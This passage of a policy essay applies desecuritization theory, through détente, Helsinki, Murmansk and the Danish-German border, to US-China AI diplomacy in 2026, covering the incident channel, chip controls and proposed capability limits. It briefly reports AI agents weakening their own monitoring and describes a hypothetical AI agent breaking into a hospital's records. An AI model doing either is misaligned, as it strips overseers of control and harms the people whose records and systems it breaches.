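If the Yugoslav case is a guide, alarm returned in 2026 because nobody had dealt with the warnings of 2023. Some evidence supports this. Governments had promised in Seoul to define severe risks, including systems that evade oversight, and then let the subject drop. When agents did weaken their own monitoring, officials had no agreed thresholds for judging how serious this was. Delayed disclosure also made several incidents worse. The Australian prime minister and the Philadelphia police were responding to minor damage, but were angry partly because nobody had told them for months.

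The differences are larger, however. The Yugoslav authorities suppressed discussion of the massacres for about four decades, whereas AI danger was missing from most official statements for a year or two and stayed in the newspapers throughout. Yugoslav politicians revived old events, but the alarm of 2026 was mainly about events involving systems that did not exist in 2023. Coxon left a company whose chief executive had been warning about AI for years, so silence there can hardly explain the resignation. More capable agents with internet access would probably have caused incidents and alarm even if every summit since Bletchley had repeated the word "catastrophic".

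A fair test would compare countries where officials kept talking about the danger with countries where they stopped, to see where alarm returned more strongly. Nobody seems to have done this. Until someone does, the growing abilities of the models are the simpler explanation for the renewed alarm, and official silence is at most a reason governments were badly prepared.

The Yugoslav case also involved people who used the memory of the old massacres against an enemy. Most people who raised the alarm about AI in 2026 wanted companies to be stricter or wanted new laws, and the bills in Congress have been drafted and debated in public. The June directive against Anthropic's models was the exception, since officials responded to a reported weakness in an American product by cutting off foreigners' access.

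## Change through stabilization: managing a rivalry that remains

Seven months after endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention risk, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. But Washington kept its chip controls, and Beijing kept building an industry that would not need American chips. If these contacts are moving AI out of emergency politics, they fit change through stabilization, in which rivals recognize each other while their conflict continues.

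### Détente as the management of a conflict

Wæver developed the thinking behind this form in the late 1980s, before he used the word "desecuritization". According to *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, he held that the conflict between East and West was "not a conflict to be solved", at least for the foreseeable future. Each bloc was based on its own idea of how to organize a society, and neither would negotiate that away. Governments could only manage the conflict and develop a culture of pursuing it without violence.

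He also thought that the structure of the two blocs had to be stable before détente was possible, and that détente had to come before political change. Political change in Eastern Europe required rulers who tolerated criticism and independent groups. Rulers who saw a petition or a strike as the first step in a Western plan to overthrow them would call it a security matter and send the police. They had less reason to do so if Western governments had given assurances that they accepted the rulers' position. On this reasoning, Western governments would get more change in the East if they promised not to force it.

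Wæver wanted the competition between the blocs to continue in forms that were "not only non-violent but also non-security". He wanted more of the contact between them to count as purely economic, social or political, and governments to claim their emergency rights less often. Détente was a halfway stage that kept some of the logic of security, since only adversaries need it, and a crisis could bring emergency politics back at any time.

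Hansen notes that German Social Democrats used "détente" as a counter-concept to "deterrence". Someone who thinks in terms of deterrence asks how many missiles will prevent an attack, while someone who thinks in terms of détente is more likely to ask what the other side fears.

### How the Helsinki process found other words for security

The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) opened in Helsinki in 1973, and two years later 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed its Final Act. In Hansen's account, Western governments and private groups used terms such as "détente" and "human rights" in the CSCE process to reassure Eastern elites that their societies could change without becoming insecure.

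Moscow wanted the conference mainly because it hoped the West would accept the borders left by the Second World War. Western governments wanted people and information to move more freely. Diplomats sorted the subjects into "baskets". The first basket, on security, covered borders, the use of force and advance notice of military manoeuvres. The second covered trade, science and the environment. The third covered family visits, marriages between citizens of different countries, travel, journalism and culture. By putting a subject into the second or third basket, governments agreed to discuss it as something other than security.

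In the first basket, the signatories called Europe's frontiers inviolable and promised not to intervene in each other's internal affairs. This reassured the Eastern governments enough to accept the third basket, although they had long treated much of what it covered as Western subversion. If a woman in Leningrad wanted to join her husband in West Germany before 1975, officials could easily treat her wish as disloyalty. Afterwards she could call it family reunification, which her government had promised to handle in a humanitarian spirit, and an official could grant her request without conceding anything about the Cold War.

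People who had taken no part in the negotiations then began to use the Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other Soviet dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record violations of it. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77, which called on their government to honor the human rights commitments it had signed. Western diplomats could regularly raise such cases at follow-up conferences in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna.

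Dissidents could use the new vocabulary to argue their case, but it gave them little protection. Soviet police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. The last members who were still free dissolved the Moscow group in 1982. By then the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended détente between the superpowers, though the CSCE conferences continued. Historians still disagree about how much the Final Act contributed to the revolutions of 1989.

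### The charge that it protects those in power

Wæver expected critics to call him "socially status quo oriented", because he wanted each side to respect the security interests of the other side's rulers. The charge has force, since Western recognition of the Czechoslovak government meant recognizing the people who kept Czech dissidents in prison. Wæver also accepted some hard consequences of his position, holding that a country leaving its alliance on its own would do great harm to détente, and that governments should not directly support the opposition in the other bloc. Like almost everyone else, he did not foresee that the Eastern alliance would dissolve a few years later.

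He answered that he endorsed neither establishment. If nobody could solve the conflict, détente was the only way to ease it. It was meant to open space for more political struggle inside the Eastern countries, which was supposed to benefit the dissidents most.

This answer depends on the claim that rulers who feel safe become more tolerant. Orlov's case is evidence against it, because the Soviet leadership arrested him even though it had just obtained the recognition it wanted. Later events fit the claim better, since Mikhail Gorbachev released many political prisoners in the late 1980s while relations with the West were improving, though he had other reasons too. Hansen leaves the question open, since détente may also set off changes nobody planned.

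### Beijing, May: "strategic stability"

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that he and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Strategic stability is a term from nuclear arms control for a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first, even in a crisis. The two presidents applied it to the whole relationship between their countries.

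The two governments have described the basis of this relationship differently. The White House named "fairness and reciprocity", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of "balance and reciprocity". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun named "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The American terms could all describe a tariff schedule. "Respect", which appears only in the Chinese statement, is the closest to what Wæver meant by recognition.

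Rivals commit themselves to little when they agree only on general principles. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a set of basic principles that ruled out seeking advantage at the other's expense, and within a few years each government was accusing the other of doing so. Agreements on particular subjects, such as missile launchers and the status of Berlin, gave détente firmer support.

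Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) also lists hostile steps that American officials took around the Beijing visit. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran attack American forces. The Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered companies to ignore the sanctions. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors made public a charge that the mayor of Arcadia, California, had worked illegally for Beijing. These steps do not rule out a détente, since rivals in one can still impose sanctions and prosecute agents. In a memo that bears more directly on AI, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. By explaining China's progress as theft, he showed that he had not accepted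 China as a legitimate competitor.

### Washington, September: a dialogue and a channel

In early September, about two weeks before Xi's return visit, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). This almost exactly matches Wæver's definition of a security claim, in which one contest decides every other question. On September 20, Bessent offered the Chinese government a way to exchange warnings.

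Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to China in Manhattan, at JPMorgan's headquarters, during talks that also covered trade. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system in which each government would tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers, and presented the idea as a line of communication rather than a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks did not cover controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has pressed hardest to reopen. The Chinese account of the talks listed AI next to trade and investment and did not mention the American proposal.

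Four days later Xi came to the White House. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes a meeting at which he urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the texts the two governments then published. The White House announced the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Both governments gave the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and promised another exchange by or in November.

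The United States and China had talked about AI before. Biden administration officials met a Chinese delegation in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Biden left office. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new dialogue therefore resumed earlier contact, and the main addition was the incident channel.

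### What the incident channel lacks

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The actual hotline of 1963 was a teletype link, and the agreement establishing it specified the cable routes and the equipment at each end. Later agreements also specified when a government had to send a message.

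| Agreement | What triggers a message | What the published text specifies |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Any emergency in which the leaders choose to use it | Circuits, routes and equipment |
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | An accidental or unexplained event that could set off a nuclear weapon, or unidentified objects on missile warning systems | Immediate notice; the weapon's owner tries to make it harmless |
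| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | A manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops | Notice at least 21 days ahead |
| US–China channel, 2026 | An "SI incident" or "AI incident" | Nothing further |

Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained what notice each side would give the other. The published texts also do not specify which office would staff the line or what steps would follow an alert.

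American officials have described the channel's scope in different ways. Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that are national security events. In his November 10 speech, he spoke of serious incidents involving a nation's own models, according to the summary of the Treasury's text in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Under the second description, the channel would not obviously cover a criminal group that attacks a bank with a freely available model from a third country, or an American laboratory that discovers a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model.

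In a hypothetical case, an AI agent made by an American company breaks into the records of a hospital in Chengdu. Noticing the break-in and telling Washington could take the company months, judging by the Medicare breach in Australia. American officials then have to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report, and find the right person in Beijing. The Chinese official who receives the message has to judge whether the Americans are reporting an accident or covering up an attack, and will probably ask for the agent's logs, which would help to answer that question. But the logs may also show how the agent got past the hospital's defences, and Washington will hesitate to give a rival a description of a working attack.

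Governments may have kept some arrangements secret, and a new channel can start with an exchange of phone numbers. The early US–Soviet hotline also left its use to the leaders' discretion. But a channel is useful only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. If both sides agreed on a list of incidents and a duty to respond to them, such a refusal would be harder because it would break a promise.

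The channel is still a security arrangement. In Wæver's terms, two governments that warn each other about dangerous events face a threat and have a response to it. Such a channel is compatible with détente, which included the hotline and the agreement on nuclear accidents, but it does not by itself move any AI question into ordinary economic or social policy.

### Kratsios and "global governance"

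Kratsios set limits on the agreement the day it became public. "International dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," he wrote in a post that Stan quotes. He said the United States was committed to diplomacy on superintelligence but rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control" for it. Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Change through stabilization does not require global governance. The Helsinki signatories deliberately made their Final Act a political commitment rather than a treaty, and no world authority enforced it, so Kratsios could have accepted all of it while still rejecting global governance. His refusal matters more for who takes part. The Helsinki conference worked by consensus among 35 states, so Finland or Malta could delay a text, and the follow-up meetings were public enough for private groups to use. If two governments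 talk about AI alone, they can end the talks whenever relations worsen, and no third state has a seat from which to object.

Beijing did not share his worry. When a journalist asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo answered that China was willing to keep talking with Washington and that the United Nations should be the main channel. Governments with such different expectations can still use a dialogue to exchange warnings, but neither can easily turn it into rules.

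### Does "super intelligence" lower or raise the alarm?

The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published the next day, uses only "artificial intelligence", as does the English text from China's State Council. Xi may have agreed to let Trump use the term, or the White House may have overstated the agreement. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump adopted the name because he disliked the word "AI". Before that, "superintelligence" had a narrower meaning, a machine far more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made that meaning familiar to researchers worried about extinction.

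The new name could lower the alarm by weakening the term's meaning. If a spelling assistant is "super intelligence", the term no longer marks a threshold that humanity has yet to cross. People who want to warn about machines beyond human control then have to find another word and explain how it differs from the official one. That would resemble silencing, because the danger would lose its name without having been addressed.

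The term "super intelligence" could also raise alarm, mainly about China, because it makes the prize of the race sound much larger than "AI" does. Aschenbrenner used the term in 2024 when he wrote that the United States had to win. The Commerce Department now uses it for the chip controls, and wrote in their November announcement of protecting "American Super Intelligence Technology". Members of Congress may find it harder to vote for selling chips to a rival when the chips are described as super intelligence rather than as processors.

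The Helsinki term "family reunification" moved a subject from the secret police to people who process applications and gave ordinary citizens a claim they could make, but "super intelligence" does neither. Trump uses it to praise a technology in which he wants to lead, so it probably raises the stakes of the contest more than it raises fear of the machines. A survey experiment like the one Hoes and Gilardi ran on catastrophe headlines could test this by describing the same system to some people as AI and to others as super intelligence. Having two names also creates a small practical problem, because outsiders would hardly guess that, in the White House's usage, an "SI incident" could be an ordinary chatbot's failure.

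### November: Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In a November 10 speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue. According to The Straits Times, the two countries expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Bessent also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The plan to exchange evaluation practices went further than the September texts, which mentioned only an exchange of views.

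Bessent's speech and the Chinese ambassador's reply came close to the language of recognition. Bessent said that reducing American dependence on China "does not reflect hostility", and he quoted Samuel Shaw, the first American consul to China, on commerce that was "in all cases equal". The ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" and making America great again could "complement each other". *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) reported both speeches. Wæver described peace in post-Cold War Europe in similar terms. Germany, France and others had different ideas of Europe, but each idea left room for the others. Xie was suggesting that the two national slogans could coexist in this way, though an ambassador would be expected to say so at a gala dinner.

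Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Trump praised a "very special relationship", and Xi said the two had to "manage differences". Xi's phrase could serve as a short definition of détente.

Trump and Xi differed on AI in their public statements. Trump opposed global regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called on the two countries to address the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*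 (2026) that Trump also spoke of agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. Trump's two positions are compatible if he meant arrangements between the two countries and objected only to global rules. His position had also shifted somewhat since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails, arguing that they might cause the United States to lose its lead.

Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026), and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump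 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The missing text matters because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first spoke of "any" military decision, but later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone selects a target. Under the second, a commander could approve an operation in the morning and let software select hundreds of targets for the rest of the day. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean making the decision or only watching a screen with the power to intervene. The 2024 Lima agreement was narrower, but it specified the decision it covered, the use of nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

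### Détente or only contact?

Hansen's account of this form suggests checking whether the rivals recognize each other as legitimate, whether they use fewer exceptional measures, and whether people have more room to debate.

The first is partly in place. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and plan a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent pointed out that none of their predecessors met this often in a single year. They have also kept some disputes out of the talks. In November, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, faced an espionage scandal over a relationship with a Chinese woman whom American security services suspected of intelligence ties. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and Bessent said the matter did not come up in Shenzhen.

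But Bessent also said that relations now depend on the friendship between the two presidents, which is a weak foundation. Recognition has to continue after the leaders who began it leave office. In Hansen's example, Hungary and its neighbours stopped treating Hungarian minorities abroad as a security issue after the Cold War. But when Hungary began granting citizenship to thousands of them in early 2011, Slovakia saw a nationalist threat, and the old tension returned.

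The recognition also does not extend to AI itself. In the arms agreements of 1972, the United States accepted that the Soviet Union was roughly its equal in nuclear weapons. Nobody in Washington proposes to accept China as an equal in AI. In the interview where he praised the military agreement, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This position is unlikely to reassure Beijing, because it makes safety depend on China staying behind.

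Exceptional measures have eased in trade. A new Board of Trade is negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and farm products and consumer goods are now subject to ordinary bargaining, though the wider tariff truce expires in January. But the board covers only goods that neither government considers sensitive, which excludes AI. The rule against renting American computing power to Chinese companies took effect on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips and that Chinese buyers were ordering few of those they could still buy.

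The summits have hardly changed the room for debate. Wæver judged détente by whether it made life easier for people inside the two blocs. An AI equivalent would let American and Chinese researchers work together on safety without coming under suspicion, or let Chinese citizens criticize how their government uses the technology. The summit texts mention neither. Experts have discussed the dialogue in public, and China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes one such discussion, held in October at the Brookings Institution in Washington. Congress is also debating several AI bills, but American politicians were arguing about AI before the presidents met.

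A further difficulty is that Wæver thought détente possible only when the basic structure was stable. In the 1970s each superpower could photograph the other's missile silos from space, and both expected the numbers to change slowly. In AI, the balance can shift with the release of a single model, and neither government can see what the other's laboratories have built but not released. Sears also expected cooperation to depend on a stable distribution of power. Stabilizing relations between two racing governments would not slow the race, so critics of détente could adapt their old objection and argue that the agreement would protect the competitors and leave everyone else exposed to the result.

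On this evidence, the United States and China have something like an early détente in trade but only contact on AI. That contact is worth having, since a warning about a runaway agent could prevent a dangerous mistake even between enemies. But it has done little to change the rivalry. Bessent's Treasury leads the dialogue with Beijing and also helped write the November chip rule.

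## Rearticulation: settling what made AI a threat

The summits and the incident channel may help Washington and Beijing live with their fears about AI, but they do not resolve any of those fears. Rearticulation requires a settlement that resolves the threat or grievance itself. Hansen's two main cases are Soviet policy in the Arctic in the late 1980s and the Danish-German border. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* she warns against reading them as cases of enemies simply becoming reasonable, since the Soviet Union was close to bankruptcy and Germany had just lost a war.

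### Gorbachev's speech in Murmansk

On October 1, 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev spoke in Murmansk, an Arctic port near the main base of the Soviet Northern Fleet. The foreign policy part of the speech, published as Gorbachev's *Let the North of the globe* (1987), ends with six proposals. The two military ones were a nuclear-free zone in northern Europe and limits on naval and air activity in the surrounding seas. The other four covered joint development of Arctic oil and gas, scientific research, environmental protection, and the Northern Sea Route along the Siberian coast, which Gorbachev offered to open to foreign ships escorted by Soviet icebreakers. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 5 October 1987* (1987), the Soviet delegation asked the UN to circulate the text as an official document, so Gorbachev clearly meant it for foreign governments.

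Hansen uses Åtland's *Mikhail Gorbachev, the Murmansk Initiative, and the Desecuritization of Interstate Relations* (2008), which presents Gorbachev's speech as the beginning of the end of the Cold War in the Arctic. Åtland writes that Gorbachev wanted to take non-military matters off the national security agenda and return them to "normal politics". Because the region was full of submarine bases, a foreign geologist's request for rock samples or a shipowner's request for a shorter route was treated first as a military question.

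The military proposals failed. In *"Murmansk Initiatives" by M. Gorbachev and Their Implementation in the Arctic Region*, Panikar, Sokolova and Vilken (2026) trace all six proposals through Soviet foreign ministry files up to 1990. The United States rejected the arms proposals, and an American spokesperson said the Soviet Union had long tried to limit Western navigation in those seas. Norway, Denmark and Iceland stayed with their NATO allies. When the Soviet Union invited the Arctic countries to a naval exercise in the Baltic in September 1988, none sent observers.

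The non-military proposals did much better. Finland called a conference on the Arctic environment, which began a series of negotiations among the Arctic states. Scientists founded the International Arctic Science Committee, Finland and the Soviet Union agreed to modernize mines on the Kola Peninsula, and Canada signed an Arctic cooperation agreement with Moscow in November 1989. Panikar and colleagues think environmental research was a good place to start because it cost little and the scientists who did it cared more about results than about the Cold War.

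Taken alone, this looks more like change through stabilization than rearticulation, because the submarines still faced each other while the scientists cooperated. Hansen calls it rearticulation because Gorbachev was recasting the whole East–West conflict at the same time. Two months after the speech, he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty abolishing their countries' intermediate-range missiles, and within a few years the conflict that had made the Arctic dangerous was over.

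Soviet weakness explains much of Gorbachev's willingness to settle. According to figures that Panikar and colleagues cite, more than 60% of Soviet mechanical engineering output in the 1980s was military. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, recalled that after studying the American plan for a missile shield, he and Gorbachev decided to find common ground "at any cost". Moscow settled a long dispute with Sweden over the Baltic seabed by accepting a quarter of the contested area. Panikar and colleagues, who work at Russian universities, conclude that the Soviet leadership often harmed the country's interests by making unilateral concessions to reach agreement. If one side later remembers a settlement as a surrender, its politicians can revive the grievance.

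Some Soviet officials resisted from the beginning. The state commission for the Arctic worried about losing control of the Northern Sea Route and asked the justice ministry for ways to protect Soviet interests. The government then wrote rules for foreign ships and justified them as environmental protection, which Panikar and colleagues suspect was partly a pretext.

The calm in the Arctic lasted about twenty years. Åtland (2010), in *Russia and its Neighbors*, describes the talk of "polar imperialism" and a new "great game" after Russian explorers planted a flag on the seabed at the North Pole in August 2007. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the other seven members of the Arctic Council suspended their work with Russia.

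### The Danish–German border

Danes and Germans fought over the duchy of Schleswig in 1848–50 and again in 1864, when Denmark lost it. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles let the inhabitants vote on which country to join, in two referendums supervised by an international commission in February and March 1920. Three quarters of the voters in the northern zone chose Denmark, the southern zone chose Germany, and the border has run between the zones ever since. Hansen traces the dispute from war, through the politics of the decades around the referendums, to a border that is arguably depoliticized today.

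The border remained in dispute after the vote. Denmark.dk's *The German minority in South Jutland* notes that the Germans who now lived in Denmark wanted to move it, and Minority Rights Group reports that minority representatives on both sides called for this in the 1930s. Germany occupied Denmark in 1940 but never annexed the region. nordics.info's *The German Minority in Southern Denmark* reports that many in the German minority cooperated with the occupiers. After the war, the minority's new organization declared its loyalty to Denmark and recognized the 1920 border. In 1955 the Danish and West German governments issued nearly identical declarations, each guaranteeing the rights of the minority on its own territory. Under these declarations, people could say for themselves which nation they belonged to, and officials were not allowed to check.

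Germany accepted the referendum as a defeated country, and Hansen calls the referendum perhaps the least bad outcome open to Germany. West Germany also had a strong reason to agree in 1955, since its application to join NATO depended on an agreement with Denmark about the minorities. Hansen describes the European Union later using the same kind of pressure, pushing countries that wanted to join to settle their disputes over minorities.

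The conflict may also have faded partly because the relative strength of the two minorities changed. In *The German-Danish Border*, Berdichevsky (1999) asks in his subtitle whether the conflict was resolved or only redefined. He found that the Danish minority south of the border, which felt abandoned when Copenhagen declined to press for a new vote in 1945, had become considerably stronger than the German minority north of it. Germans made up about 15% of the population of North Schleswig between the wars, compared with 6% to 8% now. But they keep their own cultural and political institutions, and nobody has to hide being German. This is better evidence than the quiet at the border that the declarations addressed the grievance.

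Hansen's first worry, that no settlement is ever final, fits both cases. The 1920 border took 35 years and another war to become uncontroversial. Her second worry, that a settlement may leave the original grievance unanswered, could easily apply to an AI agreement. Suppose the United States and China traded chips for a promise not to attack each other with AI, and declared the matter closed. That would give trade officials a settlement but do nothing for the scientists who warned in 2023 that the technology might escape control.

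### Three fears a settlement would have to answer

Of the many fears that governments and companies have expressed about AI, three have done the most to keep it in emergency politics between the United States and China.

| Fear | What a solution would have to contain | How the other side could check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| American: China gains a military lead through AI | Limits on the largest training runs, or on specific military uses, that bind both countries | Counting chips and data centres; inspecting records of training | The same model can serve a hospital and an army |
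| Chinese: the United States uses chips to hold China down | Published terms of access to chips, with notice before any change | Deliveries; tests of the chips for hidden functions | A president can change the terms in a day |
| Shared: people lose control of AI | Agreed tests, a level of ability at which both countries stop, a duty to report failures | Joint or outside testing; access to incident records | Developers do not know how to control systems much more capable than people |

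American politicians usually state their fear of losing the AI race in vague terms. Dario Amodei gave a more careful version in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he called China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". In *The Race to What?*, a commentary on a later Amodei essay, Bauschard (2026) asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in a model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and allies matter too. Two governments can't negotiate about "losing the race", but they could negotiate about a narrower fear, such as AI letting one of them find the other's missile submarines.

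Checking would be easiest for very large training runs, because they need tens of thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a snapshot of the weights of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for the snapshots. The inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training to check the record. They would also have to track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiles. The method would detect a forbidden training run, but it would not detect a more efficient algorithm that needs fewer chips or show how an army uses a finished model.

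josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, surveys such methods for readers who would like slower progress for everyday reasons such as jobs. The explainer covers steps that one country could take alone as well as those that need an agreement, and it starts from the game theory of why a slowdown by one country does not work. Whoever slows alone has no assurance that the other will follow, so the means of checking has to come before the promise.

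China's fear of containment is harder to settle, even though China can more easily check what the United States does. Chinese companies would know within weeks whether the chips had arrived, and Chinese engineers could examine them for the hidden functions that Beijing suspected in Nvidia's products in 2025. But Washington opened sales in 2025 and tightened the controls again in November 2026, so Beijing has little reason to rely on any export licence. An act of Congress or a treaty would be harder to reverse.

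Easing one fear can also worsen another. More chips for China would ease the Chinese fear but deepen the American one. A joint slowdown would ease the shared fear, but if it froze the present ranking, it would confirm to Beijing that the purpose was to keep China behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

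Salib's plan, like the settlements of 1920 and 1955, relies on power. But West Germany had to meet a condition to get something it wanted, while China would face a threat of the kind it already complains about. China might still sign, but if its leaders came to remember the deal as Panikar and colleagues remember Gorbachev's concessions, they would have a motive to leave it as soon as they could.

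The fear of losing control of AI differs from the other two because neither government can remove it by making concessions to the other. Each could promise to test new models, to stop training at an agreed level of ability and to report failures. Outsiders could check whether the tests took place and whether training stopped, but not whether the tests were good enough. A thorough test of a model's ability to break into computers would also reveal to a rival how useful the model is as a weapon.

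### China's plan and the call to drop the race

China made its main offer in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published "Winning the Race". Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai, and the government released an action plan for global AI governance. Li warned that AI could become a game for a few countries and companies, and he named chip shortages and barriers to talent exchange among the obstacles. The plan calls for shared infrastructure, open-source development, common standards, help for poorer countries and a larger role for the United Nations. On safety, it asks governments to assess risks, sort AI systems into tiers by how dangerous they are, and share information about threats.

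The plan addresses the fear of containment more directly than the other two, presenting it as a problem of fairness to all countries excluded from the technology. That could win China support in the Global South. But the plan gives Washington no reason to sell more chips, because it includes no limit on Chinese military AI or way to check one. The safety provisions name sensible tasks but set no level at which anyone would have to stop.

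Xi Jinping promoted the organization again at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025. In 2026 Beijing invoked the United Nations and human control, but it added no terms for a deal with Washington. The Chinese offer has therefore not changed since 2025 as a settlement with the United States, however other countries use it.

Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua researcher, has asked the United States and China to stop treating AI as a race. The proposal would be easy to adopt, and it addresses a real problem, since each government uses the other's race talk as proof of hostile intent. If the White House stopped promising to win, Chinese officials would have one less argument for emergency spending. But Hansen thinks this kind of declaration cannot desecuritize an issue by itself. If the chip controls and military programmes stayed the same, officials on both sides would discount the change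 in language.

Bauschard dislikes the race story as much as Xiao does, but he accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter an attack. This reasoning is useful for a settlement because it replaces the wish to lead with a goal that both rivals can meet at the same time, without either being ahead in everything. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and allies, and is increasingly hard to control, it is not obvious that the country that develops it first will control it.

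### What OpenAI and Anthropic offered in November

On November 30, 2026, the heads of the two leading American AI companies published proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people and a requirement that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the limits as something for AI laboratories to agree on among themselves.

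A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that limits could be based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower numbers mean better prediction. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces that actually appear, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. An agreement might forbid anyone to train a model that scores below 3 on a chosen text until its developer had shown certain safeguards.

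People can take a version of the same test. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess English text letter by letter, and estimated from their guesses that each letter carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty. A comparison "relative to people" is therefore possible in principle, though predicting text is an odd measure of human ability.

One advantage of perplexity is that an outsider with access to the model and a secret text could measure it in an afternoon. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on December 4 and offered to cooperate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for getting results. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without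 making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build the system it was supposed to prevent.

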